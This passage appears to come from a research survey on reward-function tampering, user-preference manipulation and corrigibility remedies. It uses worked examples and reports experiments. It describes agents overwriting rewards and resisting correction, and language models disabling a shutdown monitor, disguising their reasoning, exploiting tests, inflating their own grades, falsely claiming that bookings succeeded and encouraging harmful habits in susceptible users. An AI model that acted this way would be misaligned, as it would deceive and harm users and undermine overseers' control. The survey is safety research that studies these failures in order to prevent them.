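The argument starts from a diagram in which somebody has already labelled one variable "reward function" and another "preferences". Behaviour alone doesn't determine these labels, so Everitt and colleagues' definition of reward-function tampering needs them as an extra input, as explained earlier. The example of the child choosing a career shows why the definition needs them.

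Armstrong and colleagues combine everything the child might learn into a single reward for each complete history:

$$R^\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

This combined reward is 10 whenever a parent answers "banker" and 1 whenever a parent answers "doctor". A second child could have nothing to learn, but get a reward of 10 for hearing "banker" and 1 for hearing "doctor". The two children would ask the same parent in every situation. In a diagram of the first child, a path runs from the question through the reward function to the reward, while in a diagram of the second, the path runs through the parent's answer and the reward function never changes. Armstrong and colleagues point out that you can't tell from the combined reward whether a learning process is riggable, so they assess learning processes rather than the behaviour that results from them.

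The equivalence theorem makes the problem worse. Even the chess player that swaps its reward functions has an accurate diagram in which it can't influence them, so the absence of a path in one such diagram doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

A natural reply is that the labels come from the design, since the engineers who installed a reward function know which file contains it. When they apply a remedy, they also change the agent's objective rather than just redrawing the diagram of the old one. For example, current-reward-function optimisation changes what the agent does in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, so the causal path it removes matters in practice.

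This reply works well for a reward function stored on a computer, but less well for a person's preferences, which nobody installed and which have no clear boundary. Farquhar and colleagues say that dividing reality into variables is difficult and that designers can observe beliefs only partly, and they list both among the obstacles to using their method. They also say that choosing which variables to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Designers need to make that decision before they can draw the diagram, so they can't use the diagram to make it.

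### Whether training produces the agent in the diagram

A causal influence diagram has a utility node, so its author must know what the agent maximises. Uesato and colleagues ask how anyone could determine this from a learning algorithm's code, or whether the algorithm maximises anything at all. Their own decoupled Q-learning illustrates the difficulty, because it learns different behaviour with and without the correction for unlikely queries, even though the feedback is the same. The difference also appeared in the Unlock Door task, where the uncorrected version tampered in 19% of episodes and the corrected one in 12%.

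The path-specific framework contains a hint of this problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that the usual convergence proofs apply only if the default doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. Decoupled approval breaks this condition because its default comes from the policy being trained, which is why Q-learning needed the correction.

Uesato and colleagues therefore define incentives for the algorithm itself. An algorithm has aligned convergence incentives if the policy it settles on is the one the user most approves of. It has aligned update incentives if, in every state, its expected update does not lower the expected approval. Neither definition assumes a utility function. Modern training often combines several loss functions or adds auxiliary tasks, which makes it even harder to name a single quantity the system maximises. Uesato and colleagues nevertheless consider the two kinds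 of analysis complementary, because researchers can use diagrams to find designs and study the algorithm to check the assumptions behind the diagrams.

The researcher Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in 2022, that trained agents generally don't pursue reward. In his account, reward is a signal that strengthens the computations that came before it. Suppose people press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. If the robot later discovers what the button does, its training has given it no particular reason to press the button. Theorems show that reinforcement learning finds the reward-maximising policy, but they assume that the agent tries everything, including pressing the button, and a real robot won't.

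If Turner is right, the node marked "reward" doesn't represent what the trained robot wants, so cutting paths to that node may do little to change its plans. The robot could still interfere with the button for another reason, such as preventing people from training it to stop caring about rubbish. This is a form of Omohundro's argument that intelligent systems protect their goals.

One reply is that the word "goal" has two meanings. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states an agent steers towards from the success metric that shapes its learning. The two can differ once training stops, because only the target states then guide the agent's actions. If the agent keeps learning, the target states guide its actions while the success metric continues to shape its learning. The diagrams in this literature mostly describe the success metric. Everitt and colleagues say they address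 only "outer alignment", which concerns what the training process rewards, and leave aside whether the trained model adopts the same goal.

Turner's objection also applies only to algorithms that adjust a policy directly. He accepts that an idealised planner built to maximise reward would seize control of the reward, and most of the agents in the theorems above are planners of this kind. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, but he still expects that ordinary training won't produce it.

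Cutting paths has a role even in Turner's account. If tampering earns no extra reward during training, then training doesn't strengthen the computations that led to it. This is close to what an aligned update incentive guarantees, and it holds even if the agent doesn't want reward. But it doesn't establish how the agent will behave in situations unlike those in training, which Uesato and colleagues leave to future work.

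### Testing what an agent intends

Whether a trained agent pursues reward or something else is partly an empirical question. Ward and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's goal in advance. The tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. If the agent does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting.

They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the aim is to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. By this test, getting the coin was not enough of a reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course. The result supports Turner's point that a trained agent's goal can differ from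 what its designers rewarded, and shows that more varied training can align the two.

An incentive concerns optimal policies, whereas an intention is the reason for an agent's actual policy and also depends on the agent's beliefs. In a philosophical example that Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this death. Likewise, a diagram of the real world can contain a path that is missing from the agent's own model.

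Ward and colleagues proved that their behavioural test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only for a strict gain. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin instead. This suggests it had intended to get the user medical attention. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to know the recipe already. The test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about.

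### What remains when the incentive is gone

The third step of the argument, taken as a statement about objectives, follows directly from the path criterion, which applies to both incentives and intentions. An agent that is optimal for the new objective has no incentive to control the delicate variable and doesn't intend to influence it.

The variable may still change as a side effect, and side effects can be systematic. Suppose calm users click on political posts 7 times instead of 3, and the rest of the table of posts and clicks stays the same. With apolitical posts as the default, political posts now score 7 and apolitical posts 5. The recommender shows political posts to everyone and agitates everyone, just as it would if agitation were its aim. Armstrong and Gorman raise this problem for the original version of the example in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). Farquhar and colleagues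 describe the condition for it as mutual information between the delicate state and the utility, meaning that the two are statistically related. They mention a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising.

They answer that their method was never meant for unstable states. They consider stability plausible for a reward function engineers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand influence from many directions. They also suggest using path-specific agents to study side effects, since any systematic influence that remains can't come from an incentive. But they have no general way to prove that a state is stable. Anything an agent can manipulate will change under some behaviour, so stability is always a matter of degree and has to be checked case by case.

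It can fail even for a reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a TI-ignoring agent walks over a parameter tile if the tile lies on its shortest route. The evidence about people is weaker than it may appear. The 2026 experiment in which chatbots shifted moral judgements shows that people's values can be manipulated, but the chatbots were deliberately trying to change them, so it didn't measure how much values change when nothing is trying to change them.

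The other difficulty is calculating the objective. For a single step, designers can estimate the effect of an action along chosen paths by experiment. Over several steps they can't, because the robust and delicate states affect each other. Suppose that a good recommendation brings a user back the next day and that the second visit changes the user's tastes. Designers have to count the clicks from that visit but use the tastes the user would have had after the default recommendation, which might not have led to a second visit. They can't observe that combination in an experiment, because the same user can't both return and stay away.

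Designers can make the further assumptions that the calculation needs in a simulator, but elsewhere they have to approximate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the approximations they propose all remove the incentive, even when inaccurate, because the imagined delicate state does not depend on the agent's action in any of them. A bad approximation can still make the agent choose the wrong action, as the choice of default did in the example of posts and clicks.

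### Current values and hidden variables

Everitt and colleagues observe that all the remedies in their paper, except history-based rewards, keep sensitive variables out of the agent's reach in one or both of two ways.

The agent can evaluate the future using the current value of the variable. Current-reward-function optimisation does this with the reward function, and belief-based rewards do it with the agent's predictive model. The objective can instead refer to a hidden variable that the agent can't influence. Direct learning uses the intended reward function, and counterfactual learning uses the function that a safe policy would have produced. Both methods can also use the current version of the learning process, which removes any reason to tamper with it. Using current values creates time-inconsistency, which designers have to deal with. Hidden variables avoid this but are harder to specify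 and take more computation.

This pattern covers direct learning, where holding a variable at a default does not apply. A direct learner pursues the intended reward function, which is hidden and which no action can change, so the designers have no path to cut or default to choose. Instead, they have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to that function.

The pattern also shows that the fourth step of the argument leaves a lot undecided. Suppose Bob, from the previous section, is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts interacting with him. If the system keeps using the preferences he has at the start, it shows him conspiracy theories forever. If it instead uses the preferences he would have had at each step without the system, it shows him conspiracy theories once and then stops, because by then he would have returned to his natural state. Neither objective contains a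 path from the system's actions through Bob's preferences, so the path criterion treats them alike.

Designers often have a standard for choosing between the two approaches when the reward function is on a computer, because they know which function they intended and need only keep the agent from replacing it. The function is delicate because they can't enforce a reward for leaving it alone. Bob's preferences are delicate for a different reason, which is that nobody has an agreed ranking of them, and holding them at a default means choosing which ones to serve. Everitt and colleagues don't face this choice because they restrict their analysis to a single fixed task.

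## Whether a remedy for one failure works on the other

Designers who adopt a remedy need to know how it affects failures its inventors did not have in mind. In a small hypothetical example, one agent can go wrong in several ways.

An assistant acts twice for a user who wants a detailed search of an archive (D) rather than a brief summary (B). In the first step, the assistant can ask the user what to do, persuade the user to want B, or overwrite its reward with a constant 20. In the second step, the only one that gives reward, it does B or D. The reward function $R_B$ gives 10 for B and 0 for D, while $R_D$ gives 0 for B and 1 for D. The assistant starts with an equal mixture of the two, which gives 5 for B and 0.5 for D. The user installs $R_D$ if asked and $R_B$ if persuaded.

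The table shows the reward that each type of agent expects after each first step:

| Agent | Ask | Persuade | Overwrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 1 | 10 | 20 | Overwrites |
| Current reward function, TI-considering | 0.5 | 5 | 2.75 | Persuades, then does B |
| Current reward function, TI-ignoring | 5 | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Counterfactual learner that knows the user's answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | Does D after any first step |
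| Counterfactual learner that doesn't know it | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | Asks, then does D |

The standard agent counts whatever reward it will later receive, so it overwrites its reward. The TI-considering agent judges the second step by the starting mixture, but it knows that its later self will follow whichever function is then in force. Asking leads to D, which is worth 0.5 under the mixture, and persuasion leads to B, which is worth 5. After an overwrite, the later self would have no preference between B and D, and choosing at random would be worth 2.75 on average. This agent therefore has a reason to manipulate its user instead of overwriting its reward.

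The TI-ignoring agent plans as if the mixture will still apply in the second step. It expects to do B and earn 5 whatever it does first, so it has no reason to persuade, overwrite or ask. A trivial difference in penalties then determines which it does. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1 and persuasion carries none, the agent persuades the user, even though it gains nothing from changing the user's mind.

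The counterfactual learner in the table uses asking as its safe policy, so it pursues the function that asking would have installed, which is $R_D$. If it already knows this, the first step makes no difference and it does D. If it considers both answers equally likely, asking is worth $(10 + 1)/2 = 5.5$. Any other first step leaves it guessing, and its best guess is B, worth 5, so it asks. Asking gains it only 0.5, however, so if asking carried a penalty larger than that, it would write the summary without consulting anyone. A direct learner with the same beliefs makes the same choices.

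### A shifted score and a changed mind

Decoupled approval needs a separate calculation, because it learns from scores for proposed actions. Suppose that the user gives asking a score of 1 and the other two first steps 0. A persuaded user, now glad of the persuasion, gives it 10 and the others 0. After an overwrite, every score reads 20. The table shows the score that each proposal receives after each first step:

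| First step taken | Score for asking | Score for persuading | Score for overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Overwrite | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 7 | 10 | 6.7 |

An agent that requests a score only for the step it takes gets the scores on the diagonal, 1 for asking, 10 for persuading and 20 for overwriting, so it learns to overwrite. A decoupled agent that starts by choosing all three steps equally often gets, on average, the scores in the last row. Overwriting adds the same amount to every column, so it doesn't favour any step. Persuasion raises only the score for persuading, so the agent learns to persuade. If persuasion left the user's scores at 1, 0 and 0, the averages would be 7.3, 6.7 and 6.7, and the agent would learn to ask.

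As with the self-aggrandising actions described earlier, the result depends on what the agent already tends to do. Persuasion beats asking if the agent already persuades more than one-tenth as often as it asks.

The overwrite also violates the cancellation proof's assumption that tampering adds a number to the true score, because it replaces the score. Uesato and colleagues point out that constant feedback contains no information about approval. An agent that overwrites on every step would learn nothing, so it would have no incentive to continue or to stop.

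To explain decoupling, they compare it with a simpler procedure, in which the agent describes an action to a person and waits for a score before acting. In the example, the user would score persuasion before being persuaded, so it would get 0. They consider this procedure impractical and designed decoupling to have a similar effect without the wait. The two differ for persuasion, because only the simpler procedure collects the user's score before the agent has changed the user's mind. Even then, the protection is temporary, because if the assistant persuades the user by accident today, the persuaded user will score its proposals tomorrow.

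### Remedies against failures

The next table extends the comparison to the main remedies described so far. "Removed" means the agent no longer has an incentive to cause the failure, although it may still do so as a side effect. The second-to-last column covers false reports of what the user wants, and the last column covers changes to what the user wants.

| Remedy | Reward-function tampering | Input tampering | Feedback tampering | Manipulated preferences |
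|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, TI-considering | Rewriting the function: removed if it is private, uninformative and state-based. Resisting correction: untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Current reward function, TI-ignoring | Removed if the function is private and state-based | Untouched | Removed if feedback matters only through the reward function | Removed if preferences matter only through the reward function |
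| History-based rewards | Untouched | Removed if designers can find a suitable function | Untouched | Untouched |
| Belief-based rewards, TI-ignoring | Untouched | Removed if the model is private and the reward function reads beliefs correctly | Untouched | Untouched |
| Direct learning | Removed | Untouched | Removed if the agent models the data correctly and the data are private | Removed if the intended goal is fixed |
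| Counterfactual learning | Removed if the agent can predict what the safe policy would lead to | Untouched | Removed if the safe policy leaves feedback intact | Removed if the safe policy leaves the user's preferences intact |
| Decoupled approval | Removed if tampering shifts all scores equally | Untouched | Removed if tampering shifts all scores equally | Untouched |
| Approval with a short horizon (MONA) | Removed if the gain comes after the horizon | Removed if the gain comes after the horizon | Removed if the gain comes after the horizon | Removed if the gain comes after the horizon |

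Several remedies work on more than one failure, but their assumptions become harder to satisfy towards the right of the table. Engineers can often keep a reward function private by hiding a file, but they can't hide a user's preferences that way. The assumption that the intended goal is fixed is safe for a chess program but doubtful for Bob or Alice in the earlier examples.

MONA has an entry in every column because it shortens the agent's horizon whichever variable the agent might influence. In every column, it also doesn't stop the agent from influencing a variable for gain within a single step, and its protection can fail when approval depends on later outcomes. Path-specific objectives have no row because their protection depends on which variables the designers treat as delicate.

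### Protecting the learner itself

Direct learning has the only unconditional entry in the table, but that entry is more accurate for the idea than for an actual program. Everitt and colleagues note that concrete algorithms may still use an implemented reward function. A working learner contains code that turns the user's data into a reward function, and an agent may be able to alter that code.

Suppose overwriting in the example changes the learning code so that the code always returns a reward of 20. If the agent's objective is whatever the installed code will return at the end, overwriting is worth 20 and asking is worth only 5.5. The learner then behaves like the standard agent, even though the user's wishes are no easier to influence than before.

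Everitt and colleagues propose applying current-reward-function optimisation one level higher. The agent evaluates each possible future by what its *present* learning process would conclude from the data in that future. Altering the code then no longer produces a reward of 20. It only prevents the agent from learning the user's answer and leaves it with a guess worth 5, so the agent asks the user instead.

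A direct learner has to simulate what it would learn along each possible future and score that future with the resulting knowledge. A programmer could easily make the mistake of using the best estimate of the reward function from the data so far to score all future outcomes. In the example, that estimate is the starting mixture, so each first step scores 5 and the assistant has no reason to ask. Everitt and colleagues warn that this shortcut produces a TI-ignoring agent by mistake.

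The data need protection as well. Suppose the assistant can write entries in the log of the user's messages. A learner that tracks which entries it wrote would give a forged request for B no weight as evidence. But suppose the designers' formula attributes every entry to the user, while the agent's model of the world correctly predicts that it can forge one. Forging a request for B would then make the learner certain of $R_B$ and would be worth 10, more than the 5.5 for asking. The process is riggable again because the formula and the world model make different assumptions about where messages come from.

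A learner that has correctly settled on $R_D$ may also be able to fake the evidence that its task is finished, by giving its reward function a fabricated record of a detailed search. Uninfluenceable learning determines which goal the agent pursues, but it doesn't ensure that the agent accurately recognises whether it has achieved that goal.

### Combining remedies

Since each remedy leaves some failures untouched, Everitt and colleagues combine them. The design they work out in most detail joins TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimisation with belief-based rewards. At time $t$ the agent gives each policy $\pi$ the value

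$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(B_i; \theta^R_t) \;\middle|\; b_t, \theta^{PM}_t, \pi\right],$$

where $\theta^R_t$ is its present reward function, $\theta^{PM}_t$ its present predictive model, $b_t$ its present belief state, and $B_i$ a belief state that the model predicts for a later time.

Their conclusion that this agent has no instrumental goal to tamper relies on the separate analyses of its parts. In the combined model's equations, the agent's actions can change its predictive model and sensors but not its reward function, so those equations alone don't test whether the combination prevents reward-function tampering.

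Uninfluenceable learners can also use belief-based rewards, though the designers of a direct learner then have to restate the intended task in terms of the agent's beliefs. The most complete combination therefore uses direct or counterfactual learning to supply the goal, the present version of the learning process to interpret the data, and beliefs rather than raw observations to determine the reward. Designers can add the TI-ignoring fallback described earlier so that the agent doesn't resist if the user replaces the learning process. These parts are compatible because they apply to different variables, but the combination depends on private data, a correct user model and readable beliefs.

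Detection can supplement other remedies. A standard agent learned to get around the detector that Uesato and colleagues trained. But when they added the detector to an agent that already received its true reward securely, tampering fell from 6% of episodes to 2%. They recommend pairing detectors with algorithms that have no incentive to tamper, so that any tampering the detector misses goes unrewarded. They did not test a detector together with decoupled approval.

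### Ranking safety above the task

Two designs from 2025 aim to make agents corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown. Preventing a correction is a form of reward-function tampering, so these designs overlap with the remedies above.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from the result that an agent maximising a single stream of reward can't be corrigible in all environments with an off switch, catastrophic states that wrongly earn reward, and an action called REWIRE. This action fixes all later rewards at a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. The REWIRE part of the proof uses the same comparison as the first row of the example, where 20 beats 10 and 1. This part assumes that the agent values whatever reward it will later receive, so it doesn't apply to an agent that judges the future by its current reward function.

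Nayebi's alternative has five utilities in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact, and doing the task. The agent maximises

$$\alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5,$$

with gaps between the weights that are large enough to stop task reward from outweighing a safety violation. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, says only true things and keeps its impact to a minimum.

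The five utilities still add up to one number, so separating them would not help if the agent could overwrite the total. Nayebi expects engineers to hard-wire the utilities, an approach that relies on the overwrite being impossible. Current-reward-function optimisation instead removes the agent's reason to overwrite the reward.

The ranking restricts persuasion but doesn't rule it out. The truthfulness utility penalises false statements, but Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can still omit crucial information. The low-impact utility is meant to help with this. Yet among the true messages with the least measured impact, the agent picks the one that leads to the most task utility, given how the human will actually respond. In the example, the assistant could make an accurate but one-sided case for the summary, unless the designers count changes to the user's preferences as impact.

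In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi adds a measure that penalises the agent for changing its own values or getting a human to change them. Applied literally to the example, the measure would penalise both persuasion, which leads the user to install $R_B$, and asking, which leads the user to install $R_D$. It protects the goal from the agent's influence but does not distinguish manipulation from a request for guidance.

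Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi describes an overseer who approves everything. If acting is worth −2 and shutting down −1, a perfectly corrigible agent asks, receives approval and acts, even though shutting down would be less harmful. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant human who stops the agent whenever the available information suggests that stopping is better. This is the assumption that manipulation is most likely to undermine.

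The guarantee also becomes much weaker over several steps. Let $\gamma$ be the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, and $B$ the largest possible size of the task utility. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5).$$

One of these margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is larger than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights all exceed the fourth. So $\gamma$ must be below one-ninth, which means the agent must give the next step less than a ninth of the weight it gives the present one. Nayebi states a looser limit, one-third at best, and suggests clipping rewards for more patient agents. The bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At $\gamma = 0.1$, five rounds multiply the effect of any error in the learned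 utilities by 11,111. The proofs therefore give a much weaker guarantee for a long conversation than for a single decision.

If an attacker overwrites the five utilities, no general test can determine whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi shows that a test that worked for every agent and environment could also decide whether any given program eventually halts, which is known to be impossible. But checking for misbehavior within a limited number of steps is feasible.

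### Goals that accept updates

The second design changes the agent's goal so that it has no reason to avoid corrections. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, first gives the agent the ability to refuse, at no cost, any update that people send through designated channels. It then rewards the agent as if it had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting:

$$R_C(s, a_i, s') = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{I}(i = 1).$$

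Here $a_0$ means taking action $a$ and refusing updates, and $a_1$ means taking the same action and accepting them. $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the expected total reward under the original goal $G$ after a refusal, $\delta$ is the bonus, and $\mathbb{I}(i=1)$ equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. Because refusing takes no effort or resources, the agent has no reason to spend any on a way to block updates, and because accepting gives slightly more reward, it accepts. The bonus doesn't depend on whether an update arrives, so the agent has no reason to provoke one.

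Suppose that the original goal in the example is the starting mixture, and that the user's instructions arrive through a designated channel while the overwrite does not. If the assistant refused the user's update, it would keep the mixture and do B, so asking and persuading are both worth $5 + \delta$. It can't refuse the overwrite, which is worth $2.75 + \delta$. The assistant therefore avoids overwriting its reward and accepts whatever the user installs, but it is indifferent between asking and persuading.

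In effect, this agent is TI-ignoring about designated updates and TI-considering about all others. That largely resolves the earlier trade-off in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where one agent avoided the user and the other might walk over a parameter tile. An agent with a transformed goal would have no reason to avoid the user, and would go around a tile if the detour set back its goal less than the accidental change would. However, it may resist people who try to correct it in some other way. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a post that presents the same method, acknowledges this and recommends many overlapping channels, such as several shutdown buttons and a switch that triggers if anyone disrupts them. The post also notes that people can use those channels to interrupt an agent that is resisting elsewhere.

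Hudson proves that the transformed goal leads to the same actions as the original, apart from accepting updates, and performs equally well until someone requests an update. Much like the privacy assumption above, the proof assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that alters the goal or its evaluation comes too late to raise that reward. Uesato and colleagues' procedure of scoring proposals in advance relies on the same order of events.

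Preserving the original actions helps performance, but it also preserves manipulation. Suppose the original goal rewards the assistant for the user's final satisfaction, at the same rates of 10 for B and 1 for D. The user's preferences are then part of the environment rather than the agent's goal. Persuasion is worth $10 + \delta$ and asking is worth $1 + \delta$, so the assistant persuades the user, then accepts any update. The transformation removes only incentives that come from protecting the agent's goal.

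A reader of *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* objected that the method needs an estimate of what the agent would achieve by refusing updates. To learn this, the agent may have to train for a long time in an environment where it does refuse them, which seems safe only in a simulation. The reply was that training could start from a model that already understands the world well, and that the danger of early training is not specific to this method. Hudson adds that the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from blocking an update when it loses nothing by doing so, so designers should ensure that the agent loses at least a little by disrupting the channels.

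In a grid experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles that could shut it down, one of them a designated channel. Each tile triggered 90% of the time and had a button that could disable it. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active and 92% when only the designated one was. None of the alternatives reached 10%. Agents that the researchers had prevented from refusing learned to press the button that disables the designated tile, in 63% and 80% of runs, because being forced to obey the signal gave them a reason to stop it from being sent.

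The August 2026 version of the paper also tests three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected such a plan. When the prompt gave them the goal of passing the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed version of the goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests in 92% of cases, about as often as before. Hudson intended this result, since the transformation is meant to keep the original goal and remove only the resistance to shutdown. Because the instructions were in the prompt, the experiment shows that models can follow a description of such a goal, but not whether training would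 instil it.

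## Evidence from trained language models

Hudson's language models disabled their monitor because a prompt had given them a goal that made this worthwhile. Training can produce similar behaviour without a prompt describing it. In a trained model, the two failures may come from one learned disposition, such as a habit of influencing the evaluator instead of doing the task. If so, a model that learned to tamper with its reward would also become more likely to manipulate its users, and a treatment for one failure should reduce both. Training may instead teach each behaviour separately, depending on which opportunities it happened to reward, and each would then need its own treatment.

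Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a version of the first view in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They treat flattery, padded answers, faked reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different ways to exploit the gap between intended and observed reward. In their account, a model that practises such shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and small tricks can then develop into deception. This account assumes that the intended reward stays fixed, but an assistant that changes what its user wants may be changing the intended reward itself. Two behaviours can also exploit the same gap without sharing a cause inside the model.

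### A model that grades itself

The simplest way to give a language model control of its reward is to let it mark its own work. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first prove when controlling the measurement beats doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, $a_w$, is available in every state and always produces an observed reward of 1, while no honest action produces more than $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, taking $a_w$ forever earns

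$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that takes one honest action and behaves optimally afterwards earns at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ below the optimal return, so if honest work earns at most 0.9, the agent loses at least 0.1 with every honest step. The result holds even when $\gamma$ is 0, so a short horizon like MONA's doesn't help.

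Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were then trained to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between their results comes from whether the grade determined the reward.

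Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so more than half of the Selfgrade inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and close to zero or negative in the Honest condition. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, a quarter of the control model's accuracy.

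The lemma explains why the grades were inflated better than it explains why the summaries were poor. The model chooses its answer and its grade separately, so a good summary with a top grade earns as much as nonsense with a top grade. The quality of the work can therefore persist or decline without changing the reward. Mistral, for example, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

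This is a mild form of measurement tampering, because the researchers had given the model access to the channel. The experiment involved no users, so it provides no evidence about manipulating people.

### A button that satisfies the agent

The lemma applies when tampering is the best policy. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a case where abandoning the task for tampering is a mistake even by the agent's own reward. The agents are small neural networks in grid worlds, not language models. Each has three needs $h_k$, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors, which grow over time. The agent earns an internal reward for reducing them:

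$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2.$$

When these rewards are summed over an episode, all but the first and last terms cancel. Each need starts at 0.5, so no policy can collect more than $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$ in total. Solving the task, which involves fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal, adds a separate reward of up to 1.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that sets all three needs to zero, which is a form of input tampering. The best policy uses it once or twice and still solves the task, for a total of at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. Yet agents with the action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, agents with the action succeeded in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without it.

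It is less clear that the agents learned to tamper. All 80 used the action more than five times per episode, but episodes lasted over 600 steps, in which an agent acting at random would use it about 90 times. Depending on the settings, the agents used it on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% by chance. Metoyer therefore concludes that they failed to learn the task. One untested explanation is that agents acting almost at random already collect most of the capped reward when the button is available, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little influence on what they learn. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored performance on the task in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3.

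Metoyer says that the data have no direct bearing on language models. Still, they are a reason for caution when looking for a disposition to tamper, since a model that neglects its task when a reward channel is open may not have learned to seek that channel out.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from users played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the simulated conversations. In each round, they trained the next version using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones.

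The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. The model learned to encourage problems such as gambling or drinking, because users with those problems rated it highly for doing so. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When a user was undecided about a harmful activity, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who tried the activity enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. On political questions, it agreed with whatever the user believed. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned them too.

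In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only some users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The most worrying result is that, even when susceptible users were 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. It could do this even when the user descriptions did not mention gullibility. At 2%, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

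Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to preferences or values. Their models deceived and steered simulated people, but the experiment did not test whether this changed what those people wanted. The set-up with undecided users comes closest to such a test, but the researchers call it unrealistic. The models also had no access to the program that recorded the ratings, so it is unknown whether they would have altered it.

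When the researchers let a trained model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. That fits Turner's view that training can strengthen a behaviour without making the model want reward. However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) provides some evidence from a chatbot in production, reporting that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers decided that a model predicting thumbs-up was too easy to game to use directly in reinforcement learning, so they used it only as an additional score for ranking responses. This is a flaw in a measure of satisfaction and doesn't involve changing anyone's wishes.

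*Alignment Tampering* (2026) is closer to manipulated value learning. It describes how a model's existing bias, such as a preference for a brand or political view, can influence training on human feedback so that the learned reward function reinforces the bias. The model doesn't need to be aware that it is in training. A general disposition to control the evaluator would hardly explain this failure, because the process that learns the goal goes wrong even though the model isn't trying to obtain reward.

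### From flattery to the reward file

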